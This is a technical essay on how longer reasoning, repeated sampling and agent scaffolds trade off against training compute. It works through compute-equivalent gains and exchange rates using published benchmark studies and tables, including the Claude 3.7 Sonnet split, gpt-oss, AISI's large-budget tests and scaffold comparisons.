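A reasoning model improves on its predecessor partly because training changed its weights and partly because it writes far more before it answers. Developers pay for the training once, but they pay for the extra writing every time the model answers a question.

Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, since the model can run with extended thinking on or off. They attributed the gain with thinking off to training, then divided the gain with thinking on by that figure to get the contribution of longer thinking. The two contributions were roughly equal. Because they multiply, an even split of a total gain of 10 is about 3.2 each, rather than 5.

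The philosopher Toby Ord reached a different result in October 2025 from the same data on the same two models. Ord found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay slightly below that line. The vertical gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the line is the improvement from training at equal length, and the rise along the line is the improvement from writing more tokens.

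| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg's split differs from Ord's mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Ho and Berg attribute the benefit of those extra tokens to training, while Ord attributes it to the length of the output.

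In Ord's figures for MATH, 28 points came from chains up to 30 times as long, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in length. At that rate, writing two to three times as much adds 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as gains from training, along with the 6 already attributed to it, gives training 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 34% to 44%, which closes most of the gap to an even split.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the units. Ord divides up percentage points, whereas Ho and Berg divide up factors of compute, and the S-shaped curve that converts between them does so at a rate that changes with the score. Ho and Berg's method also attributes to training any amount by which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already above or below the fitted curve. Ord's comparison doesn't use that curve, but it relies on straight lines, which can't be right near 0% or 100%. With S-shaped trend lines,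 Ord still found that the gain from training at equal length was smaller than the gain from the added length.

Neither split shows what would happen if a developer supplied only one ingredient. The line in Ord's charts is for a model that had learned to use long chains of thought, so we shouldn't expect Claude 3.5 Sonnet to gain 28 points on MATH by writing 30 times as much. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that models mostly learn the most effective ways of using extra compute on a question, and that some now keep improving at lengths far beyond any they used in training. The share we assign to longer reasoning therefore also depends on how long we let the model run.

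Ord's split is more informative about the cost of using a model. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer than with thinking off, and the small improvement at equal length is all that a user gets without paying for more tokens. This extra expense may not last, because, as Epoch AI has replied to Ord's broader argument, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. The total gain is the relevant figure for judging what a model can do at its best, and the two analyses don't disagree about it.

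### From a small addition to a large share of training

The estimate was striking in 2025 because the improvement seemed to need so little training compute. Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and thought that much additional pre-training would hardly have changed the scores. R1-Zero's training used a larger share, about a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute.

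If reasoning training takes a share p of all training compute, the gain after accounting for that compute is CEG × (1 − p). For o1, p was at most about 9%, so a gain of 10 becomes 9.1 or more. If p were 50%, the same gain would fall to 5, and at 80% it would fall to 2.

Developers scaled up reasoning training quickly because it started so small. According to the essay with the Google DeepMind writers, compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Such growth has to slow once reasoning training is a large part of the budget, since tripling it then takes almost as much compute as tripling everything. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the pace could not last much more than a year. It also said that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company put its effort into post-training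 a smaller model.

Statements from the time suggest that the change came mostly after the middle of 2025. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a passage quoted by the newsletter Signal to Noise that spending on this stage was still small for every developer. In June, SemiAnalysis still described this spending as generally small compared with pre-training.

Figures for 2026 are much higher, but few are reliable. Signal to Noise reported early in the year that 80% of the compute for training frontier models was going into post-training. This is a second-hand figure for the whole industry, and post-training includes more than reasoning training. The most reliable figures are for Cursor's programming models. The consultancy Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold for Composer 1.5 and used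 more compute on it than on pre-training the base model. Cursor itself says the share reached 85% for Composer 2.5.

Cursor is unusual, though, because it built Composer 2.5 on another company's finished model and specialised it in programming, where a computer can check the work. A company that pre-trains its own much larger model and sells it for general use may well have a lower share. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen rapidly, which shows that pre-training has kept improving, although the cause could be better methods as well as more compute.

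Anthropic has disclosed a figure for total training compute but not how that total was divided. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that McCandlish confirmed the total includes reinforcement learning. This limits how much compute these models' reasoning training can have used, but reasoning training could still be almost any share of the total.

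Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of what OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax spent on research and development compute. The rest includes experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. Lambert observes that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming out of reach for those with fewer resources, much as pre-training had by the beginning of 2023.

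The gain of 10 can't simply be combined with the 2026 shares, because it describes models from 2024 and early 2025. Developers presumably expect a larger gain when they spend most of their training compute on reasoning training. How much larger depends partly on the base model. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, among models of the same size, those with more pre-training stayed ahead after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. A current estimate would need scores for one base model after several amounts of reasoning training, with answer length held fixed, and would have to count the compute for both that training and pre-training.

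## How much inference compute replaces training compute

The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning, sampling or search depends on how much inference compute the user uses. For example, how far a reasoning model improves on its predecessor depends partly on how long the user lets it think.

Davidson and colleagues compared versions of the programming system AlphaCode that wrote different numbers of candidate programs for each problem. A 300-million-parameter model writing a million candidates solved more problems than a 9-billion-parameter model writing a thousand. Training the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute, so writing 1,000 times as many programs gave the smaller model a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100, with no change to its weights.

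### A different gain for every budget

Let f(C, m) be the score of a model trained with compute C when it uses m times the inference compute of a plain answer. C′ is then the training compute at which a plain answer would score as well:

f(C′, 1) = f(C, m)

The gain C′/C is now a function of m. Researchers often summarise it as an exchange rate, the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If that rate is r, then

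CEG(m) = m^(1/r)

At a rate of 1.5, ten times the inference compute gives a gain of about 5, and 1,000 times gives a gain of 100. At a rate of 2, the gains are about 3 and 32.

The rate also depends on which model's inference compute is the baseline. AlphaCode's small model made 1,000 times as many attempts as the large one, but it has about a thirtieth of the parameters, so each attempt took about a thirtieth of the compute and the total was only about 33 times the large model's. If the baseline is the compute the small model needs for a thousand attempts, it used three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace two of training compute, a rate of 1.5. The rate falls to 0.75 if the baseline is the large model's inference compute, because the small model used only 1.5 orders of magnitude more than that. The formula for CEG(m) takes the small model's own baseline as its unit,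 so 1.5 is the rate to use in it.

### Curves of equal capability

A curve of equal capability connects all the combinations of training compute and inference compute per answer that reach the same score. If the exchange rate between the two is constant, the curve is a straight line sloping downwards on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the simplest model of this kind, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged.

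Measured curves look more like an L, sloping in the middle and flattening out along each axis. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* says that trading between training and inference compute usually works over a few orders of magnitude at most, with diminishing returns in both directions beyond that.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured such curves for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes, saved copies during training, and had the copies play while searching from 1 to 512 positions per move. At equal strength, 10 times as much training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, a rate of about 1.2. The trade stopped at one position per move, the smallest possible search. For any one network, strength followed an S-shaped curve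 as the search grew, so very large searches added little.

Language models have similar limits. A model can't spend less than it takes to write a short answer, so beyond some point extra training can't save any more inference compute. At the other end of the curve, extra attempts help only if the model has a realistic chance of success. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

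1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 63% of the time. If the chance is one in a billion, even a million attempts will produce a success only 0.1% of the time, and it makes more sense to train a better model.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, combine training and sampling in one formula:

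loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. The other letters are constants, and the loss measures how unlikely the model is to succeed at least once. With a single attempt, the last term equals G, so unlimited sampling can lower the loss by at most G. Training can reduce only the two middle terms. If those terms add up to less than G, no amount of training would let a single attempt match unlimited attempts, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined at that budget.

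Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with at most 901 million parameters, on eight simple tasks. The formula can't hold exactly at the extremes, because with a perfect way of recognising right answers, enough attempts would solve every problem the model has any chance of solving, and the loss would fall to zero.

They also show that estimates based on an average success rate exaggerate the benefit of sampling. Suppose a model solves half of the problems on 20% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula for k attempts predicts that 50 attempts will solve more than 99% of the problems, when they will actually solve about 50%.

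The best model to train also depends on the number of attempts, because a smaller model can make more of them on a fixed inference budget. Roberts and colleagues found that the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. When they trained such models, these beat models with the usual ratio over a range of inference budgets. A model that is optimal for one attempt therefore won't be optimal for a thousand, which complicates the definition of the compute-equivalent gain, since it assumes compute-optimal training.

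### Published exchange rates

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made the most widely used estimates in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results. The table gives the largest trade between training and inference compute they found for each technique, in orders of magnitude, and the last column gives the implied exchange rate.

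| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Pruning (removing weights) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Their rule of thumb was that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Later writers often state this as 1 to 2 orders of magnitude more inference compute replacing about 1 order of magnitude of training compute. The original work had no figure for chain-of-thought prompting, which people at the time mostly either used or didn't use, rather than using it to varying degrees.

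Sampling with automatic checks has the worst rate in the table but by far the longest range. A user who can test every answer automatically can increase inference compute by six orders of magnitude, for a gain of 1,000. Without a good check, extra attempts soon stop helping because nobody can tell which one is right. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical analysis, similarly finds that extra inference beats extra training if the model that rates the answers is good and the task is easy enough, and that the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

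Two later sets of figures rest largely on the same work. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord writes that ten times more inference compute often has the same effect as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute (0.5 to 1 order of magnitude), citing Jones as well as Villalobos and Atkinson. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose counting inference compute towards legal thresholds. They estimate that 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more inference compute can usually replace about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, and that in mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 can replace 3 to 4. They cite the 2023 survey, which Villalobos co-wrote, so their figures don't independently confirm it.

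Charts in the same paper show that the gain grows with inference compute. Ten times as many samples matched about five times the training compute on one test, and 1,000 times the inference compute matched more than 100 times the training compute on another. Both results fit a rate of about 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos's baseline is less clear. They estimate that compute-optimal inference for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. By the usual rules of thumb, such a model needs roughly that much for a single token, so an ordinary 1,000-token answer would already use about 1,000 times the baseline. In their worked example, they also count the increase from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ FLOP as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.

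*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the trade-off using data from current models. Ruiloba Portilla grouped public benchmark results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order of magnitude less training compute, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

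The corrected rate is almost the same as Jones's rate for Hex, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Each group spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the true difference between the groups could be from 3-fold to 30-fold. Most of the training figures for closed models are estimates, and the models come from different developers and years.

Token counts also overstate the smaller model's extra inference compute. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as it does in compute-optimal training, the smaller model needs only about a third as much compute per token. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take about 4.5 times the larger model's inference compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more.

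The study's other finding is more robust because it doesn't depend on a single ratio. On four benchmarks, the best scores levelled off as the number of tokens grew, for models from every half-year period. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens at which scores peaked increased over time. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated sampling, so the results provide little evidence about techniques like AlphaCode's.

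### The same trade in two related models

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison. The company released them together, and users can set the reasoning effort of each to low, medium or high. Epoch AI estimates that the larger model took 9 times as much compute to train as the smaller one.

Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget, but that the benefit of extra tokens varied greatly between tests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from a given increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. Each of these estimates of the gain from extra tokens comes from just two settings, low and high effort.

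Larger models tended to benefit more from extra inference on harder tests. That makes extra inference a poorer substitute for training when tasks are hard, although the study's discussion of policy describes the substitution as most effective on those tasks.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores at all three effort settings, enough to calculate rough gains. The baseline in the table is the small model at low effort, and the large model at low effort shows what 9 times more training compute would achieve. Where the small model's score at higher effort lies between these two scores, the gain is calculated by linear interpolation on the logarithm of training compute.

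| Test | 20b, low | 20b, medium | 20b, high | 120b, low | CEG of medium effort | CEG of high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | > 9 | > 9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 7 | > 9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 80.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 4 | 7 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 40.4 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

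The gain rises with effort on the tests where it can be measured, but varies widely between tests. More thinking was worth over 9 times the training compute in mathematics but hardly anything on HealthBench, where the small model at high effort still scored more than 10 points below the large one at low effort. OpenAI attributes the small model's weaker results on knowledge-heavy tests such as GPQA to its size.

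These gains are rough because the baseline consists of only two models. Low effort still involves some reasoning, so the gain over a model without any reasoning training would be different. The larger model also doesn't always score higher. With tools and high effort, the small model scored 98.7% on AIME 2025 and the large one 97.9%, though the difference means little so close to the maximum score.

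### Budgets of tens of millions of tokens

Most benchmark results come from runs that allow much less inference compute than a determined user could use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested higher limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), running up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model summarised its earlier work. It could also revise and resubmit its answers. In some runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right.

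The next table shows how much scores rose between the largest budget that published tests normally use and the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried. The last column gives the improvement per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
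| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench seems to gain little only because the usual budget was already close to the limit. Scores for all six models were still rising quickly at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems.

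Performance on computer security tasks kept improving at even larger budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the institute's short security tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks required up to 50 million. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

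AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models on the short security tasks, the estimated horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that horizons at the smaller budget were doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, about 13 months of progress would lengthen the horizon as much as using 20 times as many tokens does.

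These results show that a current model's compute-equivalent gain could be far lower at 2.5 million tokens than at 50 million. They don't provide a value for the gain, which would require plain models with known training compute. Developers have published little about how much compute these models took to train.

Newer models also make better use of long runs. Over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. On FrontierMath, the oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' gains came mainly from solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less from using fewer tokens.

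Dividing the budget among independent attempts had the opposite pattern. On average, ten shorter attempts beat one long attempt on each of the five main benchmarks, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. But the advantage was smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten attempts than with one. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Because the same number of tokens can produce quite different gains, a CEG for sampling or reasoning is incomplete without the inference budget, which should come with a description of how the model used it.

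### Where extra tokens stop helping

HealthBench is the clearest case of longer runs adding almost nothing, as all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Revising and resubmitting answers helped, as did making several separate attempts. Allowing more than one submission raised the share of good answers by 14 percentage points, with most of the gain coming within three submissions. Three short answers probably fit within 16,000 tokens, which would explain why a budget of 10 million tokens added so little.

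McFadyen and colleagues scored the model on its best submission, but in practice someone would have to identify the best one. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

The result doesn't apply to medicine in general. *Medmarks* (2026), which presents a collection of medical tests, found that both gpt-oss models did better overall with high reasoning effort than with medium. Both models also wrote more on questions they got wrong. The study calls this overthinking, but models may write more simply because a question is hard.

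*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) provides stronger evidence that thinking can become counterproductive, because it varied the token limit directly. Two models with 32 billion parameters attempted 60 AIME problems with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. The turning point depends on the model, since gpt-oss-20b at high effort averages more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem and solves over 90% of the problems.

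Agents, which work through a task in many steps, have a much higher limit. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The quality of their solutions rose throughout, but after some point each tenfold increase in tokens added less. The study compares this with making independent attempts and keeping the best one. Every tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 Elo points, because the best of ten times as many attempts beats the best of the original number 10 times out of 11. Once a long run improves more slowly than that, starting several new runs is a better use of the tokens.

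### The cost of one answer and of a billion

As with OpenAI's verifier, the extra inference compute matters much less for a single harmful answer than for a service with millions of users. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP for 50 million tokens, which is a ten-millionth of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

If each of AlphaCode's programs is 500 tokens long, a million attempts by the small model take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per problem, roughly 33 times what the large model uses for its thousand attempts. But the small model took about 6.5 × 10²² fewer FLOP to train, so it uses less compute overall until it has worked on about 235,000 problems. For the verifier, the equivalent break-even point is 650 million questions.

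A company with many users has a reason to make the opposite trade and train more so that each answer takes less compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If training with 10 times as much compute cuts inference compute by a factor of 10, the developer can use 10 units for each and provide the same quality with 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if each order of magnitude of added training compute saves r orders of magnitude of inference compute, total compute is lowest when training takes a share of r/(1 + r), which is 60% for r = 1.5. Such a company has little reason to give every user the amount of inference compute at which its model performs best, so ordinary use can understate what the model could do for someone willing to use more compute on a single task.

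How much a single user benefits still depends on whether they can recognise a correct answer. AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Someone who has to test each answer with slow laboratory work can't make use of a million attempts, even if the tokens cost very little.

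## Agent scaffolds and gains confined to some tasks

More inference compute helps only with tasks that the model can attempt. A language model by itself can describe an experiment or write a command, but it can't run the experiment or see what the command does. A scaffold gives the model these abilities, and their value is hard to express as a multiple of training compute.

### Tasks without a baseline

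Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that connected several copies of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. Told to synthesise ibuprofen, it could search the web, work out a procedure and write the code for a liquid-handling robot. GPT-4 can't make ibuprofen without the equipment, and neither could a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The baseline score is zero at every scale, so C′ doesn't exist and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

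Measuring compute saved doesn't help when the baseline model scores zero on a task. An untrained model also scores zero, so the enhanced model needs no training compute to match the baseline. The compute saved, expressed as a ratio, is therefore infinite whether the agent succeeds 1% of the time or always.

The gain can still be defined when one model scores zero without a scaffold. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests scaffolds, or harnesses, on reasoning about long texts and compares them with the same model answering directly. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0% directly and 38.5% with its best scaffold. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 60% directly, so bare models can do many of these tasks and a finite C′ plausibly exists. Calculating it would require a series of bare models with known training compute.

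The same scaffold can also raise a model's score on one task and lower it on another. With mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold that lets the model type commands, GPT-5.6-sol's score rose from 44% to 100% on one task and fell from 58% to 42% on another. With the more elaborate OpenCode, its score on the first task fell from 44% to 10%.

### Two estimates for LATS

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is one of the few scaffolds for which Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain. The model proposes several possible actions, and the scaffold carries them out, for example by running code the model has written. The scaffold then estimates how promising each result is and uses those estimates to decide where to explore next. The estimates combine feedback from the environment, the model's own ratings and its written reflections on earlier failures.

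On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold outscored GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt. Models without a scaffold can write short programs, so there is a C′, the training compute at which such a model would match GPT-3.5 with LATS. Assuming GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, the gain is more than 10.

For each problem, LATS tries five actions at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice per action, once to write and once to reflect. At eight levels, this takes 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times the inference compute of a plain answer. LATS therefore used 1.9 orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace at least one order of magnitude of training compute, which is within the range of published exchange rates between the two. Some of the improvement probably comes from running the code, which gives the model information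 that more reasoning alone would not.

The estimate of about 400 on HotpotQA is much less reliable. It converts LATS's 39-point lead over another agent, ReAct, into compute using a slope from two models without an agent. If ReAct's score rose by 30 points with ten times the training compute, the gain would be 10^(39/30), or about 20. The estimate also extrapolates over 2.6 tenfold increases in compute, but the data covers only one.

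### One scaffold against another

Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing different agents on the same tasks, since all of them can at least attempt the work. One scaffold, A, serves as the reference. If f_A(C) is the score with scaffold A and f_B(C) the score with scaffold B, then

gain of B over A = f_A⁻¹(f_B(C)) / C

C′ now exists as long as some larger model with scaffold A can match the smaller one with scaffold B. The resulting gain excludes A's own contribution, so gains measured against different reference scaffolds aren't comparable. Calculating the gain also requires scores for scaffold A with models of several sizes and known training compute, which few studies provide.

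In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a basic scaffold and kept the version that did best on validation tasks. They compared gpt-oss-20b in the optimised scaffold with gpt-oss-120b in the basic one. On LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges in a case, the smaller model led by 16 percentage points when each model had one attempt per case. The larger model took about 9 times as much compute to train, which implies that the optimised scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of more than 9 on this task.

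With 64 attempts per case, the small model solved 53 of the 100 cases in the basic scaffold and 56 in the optimised one, while the large model solved 60 in the basic one. Interpolating on the logarithm of training compute gives

gain ≈ 9^(3/7) ≈ 2.6

The optimised scaffold mostly made the small model succeed more often on cases it could already solve occasionally. The figure of 2.6 is imprecise because it depends on a net gain of three cases, with seven newly solved and four no longer solved.

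Some scaffolds do let a model solve new tasks. One HotpotQA question required finding the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The basic scaffold's second search only restated the question, and Qwen3-8B never reached the right page in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold based the second search on the results of the first, and the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. Across hard HotpotQA questions, however, none of the 40 scaffolds from one optimisation run let Qwen3-8B match Qwen3-32B in the basic scaffold, at any number of attempts.

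Most studies report only the difference in scores, in percentage points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that, in published scores, the scaffold's contribution is routinely attributed to the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed results that developers submitted between 2023 and 2025 to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran their own experiments with ten models, and Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tested three models in three scaffolds each. The table gives examples, all with the model held fixed.

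| Model | Benchmark | Scaffolds | Lowest | Highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 9 | 33.6% | 63.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 2 | 45.9% | 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ProgramBench (writing whole programs) | 4 | 42.9% | 52.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Pro, 300 tasks | 2 | 33.7% | 34.3% | Hu and colleagues |
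| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | Dan and colleagues |

The differences range from less than 1 point to almost 30. In Liu and colleagues' data, the median spread between scaffolds for one model was 15.6 points, compared with 12 points between models in one scaffold. But these were not controlled experiments. The teams differed in skill and effort, and repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model typically differed by 5.4 points.

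Kimi K3 had little room to improve at 96%. The choice of scaffold affected its token use much more. It used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in a scaffold called Pi.

Scores on small tests are very noisy. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by as much as 27 points. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an unchanged setup moved its score by 13 points.

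A scaffold also combines several parts, and some can offset the gains from others. Hu and colleagues added parts one at a time to mini-swe-agent and tested them with Qwen3.7-Max on ProgramBench. Helper agents designed for the task raised the score by 5.9 points, and tools for reading and editing files raised it by 4.6. Compressing the record of earlier work lowered the score by 4.9 points, apparently because the model lost details it needed later.

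The result can depend on the choice of reference scaffold. Liu and colleagues found two scaffolds whose ranking reversed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how well rankings of models agree between scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement.

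*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), an extreme case, tested five scaffolds on about 18 tasks with models from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. With the smallest model, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.65 in mean score. Moving to the largest model raised the score by only 0.30 in the best scaffold and 0.14 in mini-swe-agent. The smallest model scored at the floor in mini-swe-agent because the scaffold rejected its replies. With mini-swe-agent as the reference, the other scaffolds would therefore have enormous compute-equivalent gains, mostly because they accepted those replies.

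### Training a model to do without its scaffold

Training compute can replace a scaffold if training can teach the model to do what the scaffold does. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this with pairs of teachers and students in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. Each teacher was a small model in a scaffold. Each student trained on written records of its teacher's work and then had to solve similar problems alone.

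The main experiments used models with about 680,000 parameters to write correctly nested brackets and solve Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box to a target. One scaffold undid steps that a verifier flagged as unpromising. The other ran A*, a standard search algorithm, and used the model to choose which two moves to explore from each position.

Students of the same size as the model inside the teacher performed much worse than the teacher. Those trained from scratch on the records did worse than the original model without a scaffold, and those fine-tuned from the original model did about as well as it did without one. More records, longer training and different mixtures of data barely helped, so it is unlikely that the students had trained too little.

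Larger students did better. With the backtracking scaffold on Sokoban, the largest outperformed their teacher. With A*, the gap to the teacher shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as student size increased, but no student matched the teacher.

Longer reasoning also helped in a separate experiment on 20-step arithmetic problems. Gai and colleagues trained models to write only the first part of the solution before answering. Models that wrote few steps did far worse alone than in a scaffold. Accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 written steps, and models that wrote 19 or 20 did as well alone as in the scaffold. The scaffold had an unusual advantage in this test because an oracle identified which proposed steps were correct.

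A test with a real language model gave similar results. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems alone and 43.6% in a scaffold that called it 85 times and merged its attempts. A student model of the same size, trained on the scaffold's records to answer in one pass, levelled off near 36%. Adjusting more parameters in fine-tuning added only 2.2 points, but switching to a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. A finite increase in size could therefore match the scaffold's gain. This doesn't give a CEG, because the larger student had also trained on the scaffold's records and so wasn't a plain model.

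Gai and colleagues attribute the gap to a limit on what a model of a given size can compute, and prove a theorem about one such limit. The theorem concerns the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The scaffold queries the model only about whether a link exists between two given points, and keeps its own list of the points reached so far. For N points, it needs at most N² queries. The student has to work out the answer from the whole network.

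The proof has three steps:

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits of fixed depth, in a class called TC⁰, can do everything it does.
2. A chain of thought doesn't help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The number of possible chains is then small enough for such a circuit to check them all at once.
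3. The route problem is among the hardest in another class, NL. If TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL, no such student can solve every case.

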